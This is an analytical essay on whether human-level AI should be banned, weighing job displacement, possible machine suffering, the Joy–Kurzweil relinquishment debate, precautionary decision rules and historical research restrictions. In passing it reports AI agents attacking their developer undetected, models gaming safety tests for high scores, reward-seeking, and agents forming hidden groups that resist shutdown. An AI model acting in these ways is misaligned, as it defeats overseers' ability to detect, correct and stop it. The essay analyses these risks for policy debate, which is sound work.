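He also thinks imitation is a poor way to create wealth. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods, and 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Yet researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the goal is achievable, and managers find it easier to replace a worker than to redesign a business. The harm to a laid-off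 worker's family and town doesn't appear in the company's accounts, so the market rewards automation more than it should.

The weak point in this argument is that the same machine can both assist workers and reduce the number needed. If software lets each translator handle twice as many documents, it assists the translators, but their employer needs only half as many for the same work. If demand triples, jobs rise by 50%, and if demand grows by only half, jobs fall by 25%. Brynjolfsson's own example is the jet engine, which made each pilot far more productive and increased demand for flights so much that airlines hired more pilots. That outcome depended on passenger demand as much as on the engine. A human-level machine can by definition do most of what a worker does, so employers don't have to use it as an assistant.

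The Turing Trap therefore supports funding different designs and correcting the incentives that favour replacing people. It is a weak argument for a ban, and Brynjolfsson expects human-like AI to bring enormous benefits.

Evidence from the job market is mixed so far. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The figure doesn't mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. If employment of their less-exposed peers had grown by 10%, for example, the gap would mean that employment in the exposed occupations had shrunk by 11%.

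In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) tested the Turing Trap more directly. They found that the changes were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than augments it, and that excluding technology companies made little difference.

Critics offer other explanations, such as interest rates, which economists at Google blamed, according to Fortune (2026). SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That timing slightly supports the interest-rate explanation, because central banks were raising rates that year and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November. But the earlier rise in rates less naturally explains a gap that was still widening in 2026.

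Results from other countries don't settle the matter. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. If the American gap is real, it could matter more than its size suggests, because all experienced staff start as beginners. Employers could protect training posts without giving up AI.

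Some critics oppose building machines that imitate people at all. The world already has more than eight billion people, and the most useful robots so far each do one job, such as welding car bodies. On this view, engineers should build machines for work that is bad for people, like searching a burning building, and leave other work to humans. Single-purpose machines also put people out of work, but only one task at a time, so workers have other jobs to move to.

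Specialised systems tend to fail when something unexpected happens, as Brynjolfsson points out, and a burning building is unpredictable. A robot that could cope there might need much of the general ability its designers were trying to avoid. Single-purpose design works best where the job is narrow and the conditions are stable, as in a car factory. If everyone built only single-purpose machines, nobody would build a human-level one, so as a general rule this approach has much the same effect as a ban.

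### Machines that might suffer

All these objections concern harm to people, but the philosopher Thomas Metzinger worries more that machines could begin to suffer before their makers noticed. In 2013 he proposed that nobody should create conscious suffering in artificial beings, or even risk creating it, without good reasons. In 2021 he called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it.

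Beckers, in *AAAI* (short for "an Argument Against Artificial Intelligence"), tries to show that people who worry about superintelligence should worry about this too. He begins with four assumptions:

1. An AI can have some human mental properties that come in degrees.
2. If it can have such a property, it can have it far beyond the human level.
3. Intelligence is one of these properties.
4. Suffering is another.

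The first three assumptions imply that superintelligence is possible. Adding the fourth implies that "supersuffering", suffering far worse than any human could experience, is possible too. Beckers doubts some of these assumptions himself, but he claims that anyone who accepts them has a duty to oppose creating conscious AI.

Beckers then rejects three possible excuses for taking the risk. One is that everything people do might eventually cause extreme suffering; for example, a cure for cancer could save the life of a future dictator. He replies that no acceptable plan can rule out extreme human suffering, while people can certainly prevent AI suffering by never building such an AI.

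Another excuse is that the machines might feel extreme pleasure instead. Beckers answers that causing suffering is worse than causing an equal amount of pleasure is good, and that the difference grows with intensity. Few people would press a button with an even chance of breaking one stranger's leg or healing another stranger's broken leg.

The last excuse is that AI would greatly benefit humanity. Beckers argues that a being's suffering counts equally whether it is human or not, and that people might flourish just as well without conscious AI. He concludes that the possibility of supersuffering takes priority over these benefits, so humanity should not try to create a conscious AI. He would withdraw this conclusion if someone found a method certain to avoid supersuffering.

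The second assumption is the most doubtful. Machines already exceed people at many intellectual tasks, but nobody has shown that a machine suffers at all, let alone more intensely than a person. This difference in evidence is a reason to treat intelligence and suffering differently, though Beckers thinks it would be arbitrary to accept the assumption for intelligence and reject it for suffering.

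The argument doesn't depend on supersuffering, however, because developers can copy machines. Suppose a fault made all 100,000 copies imagined earlier, running at five times human speed, suffer for one day before anyone noticed. If what counts is how long the suffering feels, the total would be 500,000 days, or about 1,370 years, even if no copy ever felt worse than a person can.

Being able to avoid a harm with certainty also doesn't by itself make it wrong to risk that harm. Governments could prevent every death in a plane crash by banning planes, but hardly anyone thinks that settles whether people should fly. Beckers also lets an extremely bad outcome outweigh all benefits, however unlikely it is. Anyone who rejects this reasoning when Bostrom applies it to trillions of future people should be equally suspicious of it here. A more modest argument still holds. If there is a realistic chance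 that the machines can suffer, their numbers make it a serious moral problem, and the 62 million people who die each year don't cancel it out.

Metzinger and Beckers object to conscious machines, but a human-level machine needs only to perceive and decide well. If engineers could build one without consciousness, neither objection would apply. Fasulo (2020), in *On the Construction of Artificial Moral Agents*, would similarly allow artificial agents but not ones with the consciousness and free will that would make them moral agents. He argues that nobody has a duty to create such beings unless conscious existence would otherwise end. But there is no agreed test for consciousness, so engineers can't yet check whether a machine lacks it. For someone who thinks the chance of suffering is substantial, that is a good argument for a moratorium until such a test exists.

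Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity*, accepts that developers could be making AI systems that suffer continuously. But he thinks well-meaning developers shouldn't hold back too much, because less scrupulous ones are already among the leaders in AI development. This is a weak defence against this objection, because a kind developer relieves the suffering of other developers' machines only if its rivals copy its methods or lose customers to it.

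Anthropic took a much smaller step than a moratorium in October 2026, when it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, effective from November 12. According to Business Standard, the rule covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. The ban restricts users very little, so it is reasonable even if the chance of suffering is small. But it deals only with cruel users, while Metzinger and Beckers worry more about unintended suffering, for instance during training.

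Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reports that he also called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This concern is serious, since a machine that values its own welfare has one more reason to avoid being switched off. But it applies to how models are trained, and a company can forbid cruelty to its models without teaching them to demand protection. The argument is also a problem for anyone who hopes to build conscious machines and keep them obedient. If Suleyman is right about control, he and Metzinger both have reason to want machines with no welfare to protect.

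## Does a dangerous technology call for caution or prohibition?

Metzinger's moratorium is part of an older dispute about whether there are machines that researchers should not build. The best-known exchange began in April 2000 with an essay by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. The replies to Joy contain most of the arguments that people now use for and against a ban on human-level machines.

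### Joy and his critics

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered germ or a self-reproducing robot could repeat a single mistake millions of times. Building a nuclear weapon also took rare materials and large facilities, whereas Joy expected that small groups could misuse the new technologies with little more than knowledge. He thought computers would be powerful enough for human-level robots by about 2030.

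Joy thought any defence strong enough to work would itself be dangerous. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system to hunt down runaway nanomachines, but Joy pointed out that it might attack living things instead. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He admitted that compliance would be hard to verify because inspectors would need access to commercial laboratories and computer networks. But he thought verification was possible, and the American decision to give up biological weapons encouraged him.

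Joy never said exactly which research on robots should stop. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, thought this was the main question. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted that the dangers were real but objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that this would drive the work underground, where terrorists would have a monopoly on the expertise, and would deny treatments to people with cancer.

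Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up particular designs but continue working in the field. For example, nanotechnologists could agree not to build anything that can reproduce in the natural environment, or could design machines that have to get the instructions for copying themselves from a secure central server. He also wanted ethical guidelines, regulatory oversight and technical defences against each danger.

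The philosopher Max More doubted that even these limits would hold, because careless developers would ignore them. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called global relinquishment a "utopian fantasy", since six billion people would never all agree to it. He wanted open societies to speed up so that they would have the best defences. He also thought relinquishment was unethical, because ageing and death were already causing a "serial extinction" of human beings, one at a time. More wrote that even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds of survival, it might not be the right choice for people who value knowledge and progress more than mere survival. People may put progress ahead of their own survival, but More was also making that choice for people who don't share his values.

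Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, questioned whether anyone could know which technologies to give up. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes him as saying that people still can't tell whether cars have been good for society on balance, so they can hardly judge inventions in advance. He wanted to wait for evidence that a danger was more than imagined.

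Some evidence of that kind has existed since the attack on Hugging Face. Dertouzos's doubt about foresight also applies to benefits, because anyone who can't predict a technology's harms can't be sure its benefits will exceed them. A government can require cars to have brakes without first settling whether cars are good overall.

These replies, together with one that the AI researcher Pei Wang made in 2012, add up to an argument for scientific caution:

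1. People can learn how to make a technology safe only by working on it.
2. A ban pushes the work towards less careful people.
3. A ban gives up the benefits.
4. People can correct errors as they appear.
5. So a dangerous technology calls for careful research and not for prohibition.

### Learning by building

In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety research group, wanted researchers to speed up work on safety and slow down work on capability. Wang replied that a general AI would have to be adaptive, so its aims would change with experience, whatever its designers had put in at the start. He said designers could no more guarantee a safe AI than parents could guarantee that their baby would never become a criminal.

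Safety would therefore depend mainly on education, and researchers would learn how to educate such machines by working with "baby" ones. Wang thought people had no chance of knowing how to make a general AI safe until they knew how to build one. He added that banning research because of imaginary risks does as much damage as risky research.

Muehlhauser asked whether more research brings more safety in every subject. The virologist Ron Fouchier had recently altered the H5N1 bird flu virus, and Muehlhauser asked whether scientists should therefore try to make it even deadlier. He said he was only trying to understand Wang's principle and wasn't broadly comparing AI with a supervirus. Wang didn't answer directly. He said nobody had the evidence to ask other people to slow their research down.

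The flu example shows that some research creates the danger it investigates, though scientists can test vaccines or track how a virus spreads without making it deadlier. Wang's defenders could reply that virologists in 2012 had a century of knowledge, while AI researchers were closer to Dmitri Ivanovsky, who found in 1892 that whatever was infecting tobacco plants could pass through a filter that trapped bacteria. Nobody could have written sensible safety rules for viruses before then. That would have been a fair reply in 2012, but researchers now have much more evidence about how AI systems go wrong.

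One reader of the dialogue argued that if nobody can design a safe AI, and people often fail even at educating children, then Wang has given a reason not to build AI. Another reader answered that most badly raised children become ordinary adults, and a third asked how dangerous an ordinary adult would be with superhuman power.

Events since 2012 have partly supported Wang. Højmark and colleagues needed real models to measure how training made a model seek reward, and their results fit Wang's view that a machine's aims depend heavily on its experience. But Omohundro predicted in 2008, without such models to study, that AI systems would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The models in the reward-seeking experiment were also well behind the leading ones by the time the results appeared.

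Researchers need machines to study, but not always the most capable ones they could build. They could keep learning from existing models during a pause, which weakens the case against one. That case still has some force because some failures appear only in more capable systems. For example, nobody had seen 1,200 agents organise themselves through an improvised message board before agents became capable of it.

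### Driving the work elsewhere

Kurzweil and More feared that a ban would stop careful people and leave the field to careless ones. How much this matters depends on how much more dangerous the careless builders' machines would be and how well the ban works. Suppose that without a ban, careful builders have a 90% chance of finishing a human-level machine this decade, and that their machine would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, for an overall risk of 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. If a careless builders' machine would have a 40% chance of causing one, a ban that only they ignore is safer as long as their chance of finishing under the ban is below 0.09/0.4, or 22.5%.

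Now suppose the careful builders' machine would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk without a ban would then be 27%, so the ban is safer if the careless builders' chance of finishing is below 67.5%. These figures are invented, but they show that the objection relies on the leading companies being much more careful than their rivals. That is harder to assume after OpenAI failed for days to notice an attack by its own agents.

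Careful builders can also help careless ones catch up. Joy thought this partly explained the American decision to abandon biological weapons. Creating them would have taken an enormous effort, but rogue states and terrorists could then have copied them easily. AI companies recognise a similar problem. Anthropic withheld details of how it had sped up its research because they could help other developers do the same. More's plan to race ahead and build defences would therefore also speed up the people he wanted to defend against, unless the leaders could keep their methods secret.

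### Giving up the benefits

Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers were cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the technology. This is a good objection to banning biotechnology, but a ban on human-level machines could leave most medical research alone. People would lose only the benefits that need such machines, and only while the ban lasted. That loss could still be very large if Bostrom is right that systems short of superintelligence would do little to reduce the 62 million deaths a year.

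Banning a whole field gives up more than banning a few designs, so Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment seems the obvious compromise. But he also endorsed a claim he quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who wanted to abolish all technology. Kaczynski claimed that technology is a unified system whose good parts can't survive without the bad. Taken literally, that rules out fine-grained relinquishment too. Kurzweil could answer that individual designs often don't depend on one another, though whole fields do.

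In AI, even designs are hard to sort into safe and dangerous ones, because the same general model can help prove a theorem and break into a server. Limits on how people run a model may be easier to set than limits on what it can do. The nearest equivalent of Kurzweil's central server would be a rule that a model must be able to run only on its developer's computers. This rule would preserve most of the benefits and make uncontrolled copying harder, but only if the developer's security held.

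### Errors nobody can correct

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that people can manage self-replicating technology. When these viruses first appeared, some people feared they would destroy computer networks. Defences improved, and he estimated the damage at much less than a tenth of 1% of the benefits of computing. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses don't kill people, and answered that people would respond far more vigorously to something that did.

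A vigorous response helps only if people survive the first attack and still control the means to respond. Defences against computer viruses improved because each outbreak left programmers alive, with working computers and a sample of the virus to study. If the first serious error with a human-level machine were irreversible, nobody could use what they learned from it. The fourth premise, on which the argument for caution most depends, would then be false.

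Even if each error has only a small chance of being irreversible, the risk adds up. Suppose people have to make ten serious errors before they learn how to prevent more, and each has a 5% chance of being irreversible. Their chance of avoiding an irreversible error is 0.95^10, or about 60%. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty* calls ruin a statistical certainty for anyone who keeps repeating an action that risks it, just as someone who keeps jumping from a two-storey building will eventually die.

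That is true if the danger stays the same each time, but people can learn between attempts. If they learned enough from each error to halve the chance that the next one would be irreversible, the chances would be 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on. They would then have about a 90% chance of surviving, no matter how many errors they made. So scientific caution can work despite some risk of ruin, if people learn fast enough. But half of the total risk in this example comes from the first error, before they have learned anything.

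Governments also often find it hard to act early. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. His example of poor foresight was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which was most worried about dust from the roads.

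Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can easily correct later, which is close to scientific caution. But his dilemma concerned changes that are difficult, like rebuilding cities around something other than cars, whereas change may be impossible if people lose control of AI.

The historian Michael Bess bases *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI* on that fear. He argues that people will find out what such machines are like only by creating them and dealing with them, and that by then it will be much too late if things go badly. Wang and Bess agree that people have to build the machine to understand it, but Wang concludes that researchers should build it and Bess concludes that they should not.

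Bess thinks safety features can't resolve this, because a machine is either unable to get around its restrictions, and so of limited use, or intelligent enough to defeat any failsafe. He would defer building such machines indefinitely, until people are "completely certain" that they would do no harm. Nobody can be completely certain of that about any machine, so in practice this would be a permanent ban.

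His choice between weak machines and uncontrollable ones is also too stark. A machine that can get around a restriction may have no reason to. Nurses are intelligent enough to steal drugs from the ward, but most don't, and the hospital locks the cabinet in case one tries. A machine could similarly be both useful and safe if its aims were generally good and its restrictions caught most of the exceptions, though nobody can yet check a machine's aims.

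### The precautionary principle

Bess bases his conclusion on the precautionary principle, which comes in weak and strong forms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* takes its example of the weak form from the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Its stronger example comes from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. They wanted governments to take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and to make the people behind it bear the burden of proof.

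The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so the principle forbids them all. For example, a government that used the principle to ban human-level machines because they might kill people would also have to reject the ban, since people might die without cures the machines could have found.

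Sunstein argues that the principle seems helpful because people usually look at only some of the risks. They dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, and they fear unfamiliar dangers more than familiar ones. This may explain some of the support for a ban, since an AI takeover is frightening and new while deaths from old age get little attention. But it doesn't show that the two risks are equal. The deaths that a delay causes are permanent for those who die, but humanity can still end the delay, whereas it can't undo its own extinction.

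The weak form avoids Sunstein's objection because it only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* uses a version of it to support its claim that governments have a legal duty to regulate AI. Either safety testing or a ban could satisfy that duty, so the weak form doesn't show which is better.

Price (2023) offers a simpler rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar*: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. The rule is sensible but hard to apply if the acceptable probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths. Suppose a company may ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing 100 people. It could then ignore a risk to all 8.2 billion people only if the chance were below about 1 in 80 trillion, which nobody could show.

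More had a similar worry when he compared Joy's reasoning with Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. The comparison would be a fair criticism of someone who feared a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster, but even the sceptical superforecasters' estimate for AI is billions of times higher. More also objected that Joy, like Pascal, understated the drawbacks of the safe choice and overstated its chance of working. This objection is better because it applies however high the risk is.

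### Planning for the worst case

Some philosophers formalize the precautionary principle as maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin needs no probabilities, so it seems well suited to AI, which *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* mentions as a possible case where people can't assign probabilities to outcomes. But it is too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option worth 7 or 6, depending on what happens, and another worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

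The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that people should use maximin only under four conditions:

1. They can't know the probabilities, or know them only very insecurely.
2. They care relatively little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

Building human-level machines clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes and probably the one about unknown probabilities. Since July it has been hard to call the threat unrealistic, though people still dispute how far an AI system could get. The hardest condition to meet is that people care little about the potential gains. A healthy 20-year-old might care little about centuries of extra life compared with keeping the life she has, but a patient with a year to live cares a great deal about a cure.

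A rival rule, minimax regret, takes lost benefits into account. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best one available in the same circumstances, and the rule selects the option with the smallest maximum possible regret. The table applies both rules to Bostrom's assumptions, under which people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch. While they wait, people die at today's rate of 0.76% a year. The entries are average years of remaining life.

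| Option | Machine is already safe | Three years of work would make it safe | Machine can never be safe | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,371 |
| Wait three years, then launch | 1,371 | 1,371 | 3 | 3 | 37 |
| Never launch | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,360 |

Under maximin, the choice is never to launch, while under minimax regret it is to wait three years. Either rule could be called precautionary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hansson favours maximin because precaution means avoiding the worst case, while the economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

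The middle row assumes that people launch after three years whatever they have learned. If they could recognise a machine that would never be safe, they would cancel the launch, and the 3 in that row would become 40. Waiting would then be at least as good as never launching in every column, so the two rules would no longer give a reason to prefer a permanent ban to a conditional one. This makes reliable safety tests extremely valuable. If a machine could pass the tests by aiming at high scores, people could not rely on them to decide when to cancel, and the 3 would not change.

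The bottom row is right only if a ban works. If someone might ignore the ban and launch an unsafe machine, its worst outcome is also close to zero, and maximin gives little guidance. People would then have to judge how likely each disaster is, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

Philosophers disagree about whether any such rule can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's attempt and argues that precaution is a collection of different practices. Stewart, in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that some exact versions of such a rule conflict with other standards of rational choice, even when people can't assign probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends the milder view that people should give worse outcomes extra weight but need not ignore the rest. This seems the most useful version for AI because it lets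 people take both extinction and the daily deaths seriously, though it doesn't specify how much extra weight extinction should get.

### Who has to prove what?

Sunstein's critics answer that the strong precautionary principle was never meant to forbid all risk. Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, reads it as a rule about the burden of proof that requires companies to research the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt. On this reading, a regulator can still weigh a product's benefits against its risks.

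In 2004, Max More proposed the proactionary principle, which treats the freedom to innovate as valuable in itself and shifts the burden of proof to people who want restrictions. They must also count the benefits that a restriction would prevent. This corrects a real bias in the strong precautionary principle, but More relied on people learning by experiment, which works well when an experiment can harm only those who agreed to it and much less well when it could harm everyone.

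*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (David Klotz, August 2026) puts the burden on builders because Klotz doubts that general intelligence helps a species last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long as humans, and brainpower isn't among the traits that biologists link to surviving mass extinctions. Humans also seem to be the only species that has invented ways to wipe itself out. Klotz suspects that any general intelligence would create such dangers, because the understanding that gives it power over the world also lets it do damage it can't foresee.

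There is little evidence for this, since biologists have only one species with human-level intelligence to study. Klotz acknowledges that intelligent beings might prevent an extinction, for instance by deflecting an asteroid, which horseshoe crabs can't do. But if he is right, even perfect alignment wouldn't be enough, because an obedient machine could still help people invent something catastrophic. Builders would also have to show that people could cope with whatever the machine made possible.

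Klotz says that putting the burden of proof on builders doesn't amount to a ban, but whether it does depends on how much proof they must provide. If a regulator wanted 95% confidence that a launch has less than a 1% chance of disaster, testing alone would take 299 independent launches without a disaster, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. Nobody can run that experiment if the disaster is the end of humanity. Builders would have to argue from smaller tests and from an understanding of how the machine works, and that understanding is still poor.

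People who want restrictions have the same difficulty under More's principle, because they can't prove that a machine would cause a catastrophe until it has caused one. With the present evidence, whichever side has to prove its case will probably lose, so choosing which side bears a strict burden of proof more or less decides whether there is a ban.

A burden of proof that grows with the danger is easier to defend. A company could train a slightly more capable model on modest evidence, but would need much stronger evidence to let it run unsupervised or do most of the research on its successor. Scientific caution is supposed to work this way, and it doesn't require proof that a machine is safe before anyone has begun to build it. The rule still needs a point at which the builders stop if they don't have the evidence.

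### When each policy is the better one

Scientific caution is a better policy than prohibition when people could notice and repair the worst failure the next step might plausibly cause, and when each step teaches them enough to make later ones safer. It also requires builders who will stop after a bad result.

A conditional prohibition is better when the next step might go irreversibly wrong, researchers still have plenty to learn from existing machines, and the prohibition would make an unsafe launch less likely overall. If it would mainly stop careful builders while careless ones were close behind, the careful builders would do better to slow down only as much as their lead allowed.

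At some point, researchers may learn little more from existing machines. Waiting longer would then lead to more deaths without reducing the risk, and people would have to choose between accepting the remaining danger and giving up the machine for good. Giving it up for good makes most sense if that danger is still high, or if safer, narrower machines could provide most of the benefits.

The right policy can change as machines improve. METR thinks the agents in its list of incidents couldn't have survived a determined effort to shut them down, so people can probably still correct errors at that level, which favours caution over prohibition. But if agents could set up the kind of hidden group that Cotra expects, and protect it from discovery and shutdown, people could no longer count on being able to correct mistakes. An irreversible failure would come too late to serve as a warning, so they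 would need to have agreed beforehand on what evidence would make them stop.

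## What happened when other dangerous technologies were restricted?

Biologists made a similar agreement in 1974, when they paused some recombinant DNA experiments before the technique had hurt anyone. This is the best evidence that scientific caution can work. Attempts to restrict other technologies have had mixed results. In the worst case, the Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly built biological weapons.

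### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biochemists learned to splice genes from one species into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was working with genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, his colleague Robert Pollack worried that these genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be sure his staff were safe, so he held off. But by the summer of 1973, a group including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*.

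In July 1974, Berg and other leading biologists published a letter in *Science* asking for a moratorium until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied. Seven months later, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict rules. They judged a few experiments too dangerous to attempt yet. In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued guidelines based on their recommendations.

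The guidelines matched the safeguards to the danger of each experiment. Four levels of physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Three levels of biological containment limited the bacteria's ability to live outside the laboratory. At the middle level, researchers had to use a strain so weakened that, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside. A litre of dense culture contains about a trillion bacteria, so spilling a litre would still leave about 10,000 alive. At the top level, researchers also had to test the strain by feeding it to animals.

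Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and from 1979 the NIH loosened the rules in stages. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin from engineered bacteria.

Scientific caution worked as intended here, and the general halt lasted only seven months. But conditions made restraint easier. NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money from anyone who broke the guidelines, so Congress never had to pass a law. Commercial pressure was only beginning (Stanford applied for a patent on the technique during the moratorium). The episode shows that scientists can stop and wait for evidence, but because the danger turned out to be small, we don't know whether their safeguards would have contained a truly dangerous organism.

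### Viruses made more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared that an accident or an attack with such a virus could start a pandemic. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this work, but it lasted a year while governments worked out rules.

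The US government imposed a longer pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and resumed it in December 2017 with a review of each risky project. The unresolved dispute over whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident later made this research a political issue. In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding again and ordered a new policy, but the White House missed its own deadline for producing it. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, said he saw no practical reason for the delay (Reason, 2025).

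The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work that could seriously harm society, for example by making a germ spread more easily or resist treatment. An independent panel reviews borderline proposals. If a project unexpectedly starts to look like forbidden research, the scientist in charge must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

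NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the policy as the first explicit prohibition of high-risk life sciences research, but the policy forbids only the use of federal money. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law.

Researchers generally obeyed the pauses, but nobody knows whether the pauses prevented an accident, and the losses are just as hard to measure. Infectious disease experts warn in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The 2026 policy is also the fifth since 2012, so a scientist planning a five-year project has had little idea what the government would allow by the end.

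### Two weapons treaties

NIH could rely on its control of research money, but nobody has similar control over an army. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. His advisers doubted that the weapons had much military use, and the country already had nuclear weapons as a deterrent. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it has no system of inspections.

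The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, joined it and secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and studied anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia didn't admit to it until 1992.

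Such a large breach stayed hidden for so long partly because vaccine factories and germ weapons factories use similar equipment. This case supports Kurzweil and More's fear that a ban leaves the work to less scrupulous people. But an American programme wouldn't have prevented the leak at Sverdlovsk, and Joy thought it would have given other countries more to copy. The treaty also made these weapons disreputable enough that no state now openly claims a right to them. It still lacks a way to catch cheats. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, partly to protect companies' secrets.

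Countries showed restraint with nuclear weapons only after building them. In October 1949, a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government not to develop the hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead anyway three months later, and the Soviet Union soon had a hydrogen bomb too.

Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has gone much better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, yet only nine do today. Most other countries have joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors check that their nuclear plants aren't supplying material for bombs. *Paths Untaken* (Matthijs Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) reports that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them (71% to 76%, if nine survive). But all five countries that had tested a bomb by 1967 still have nuclear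 weapons.

### Gene-edited babies

Editing an embryo's DNA can change every cell of the future child, who can pass the changes on. Scientists fear inherited mistakes, and many people fear a market in "designer babies". In 2015 a UNESCO committee recommended a moratorium, as *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* describes. That December, an international summit in Washington concluded that going ahead would be "irresponsible" until scientists knew more about the risks and society broadly agreed.

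In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but fertility clinics already had ways to prevent a father from passing it on, so the girls bore the risks of editing for little benefit. According to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, more than 100 Chinese scientists and scholars denounced the trial the next day. In December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, and it also sentenced two of his colleagues. Apart from a reported third baby from the same experiment, no other births from edited embryos are publicly known.

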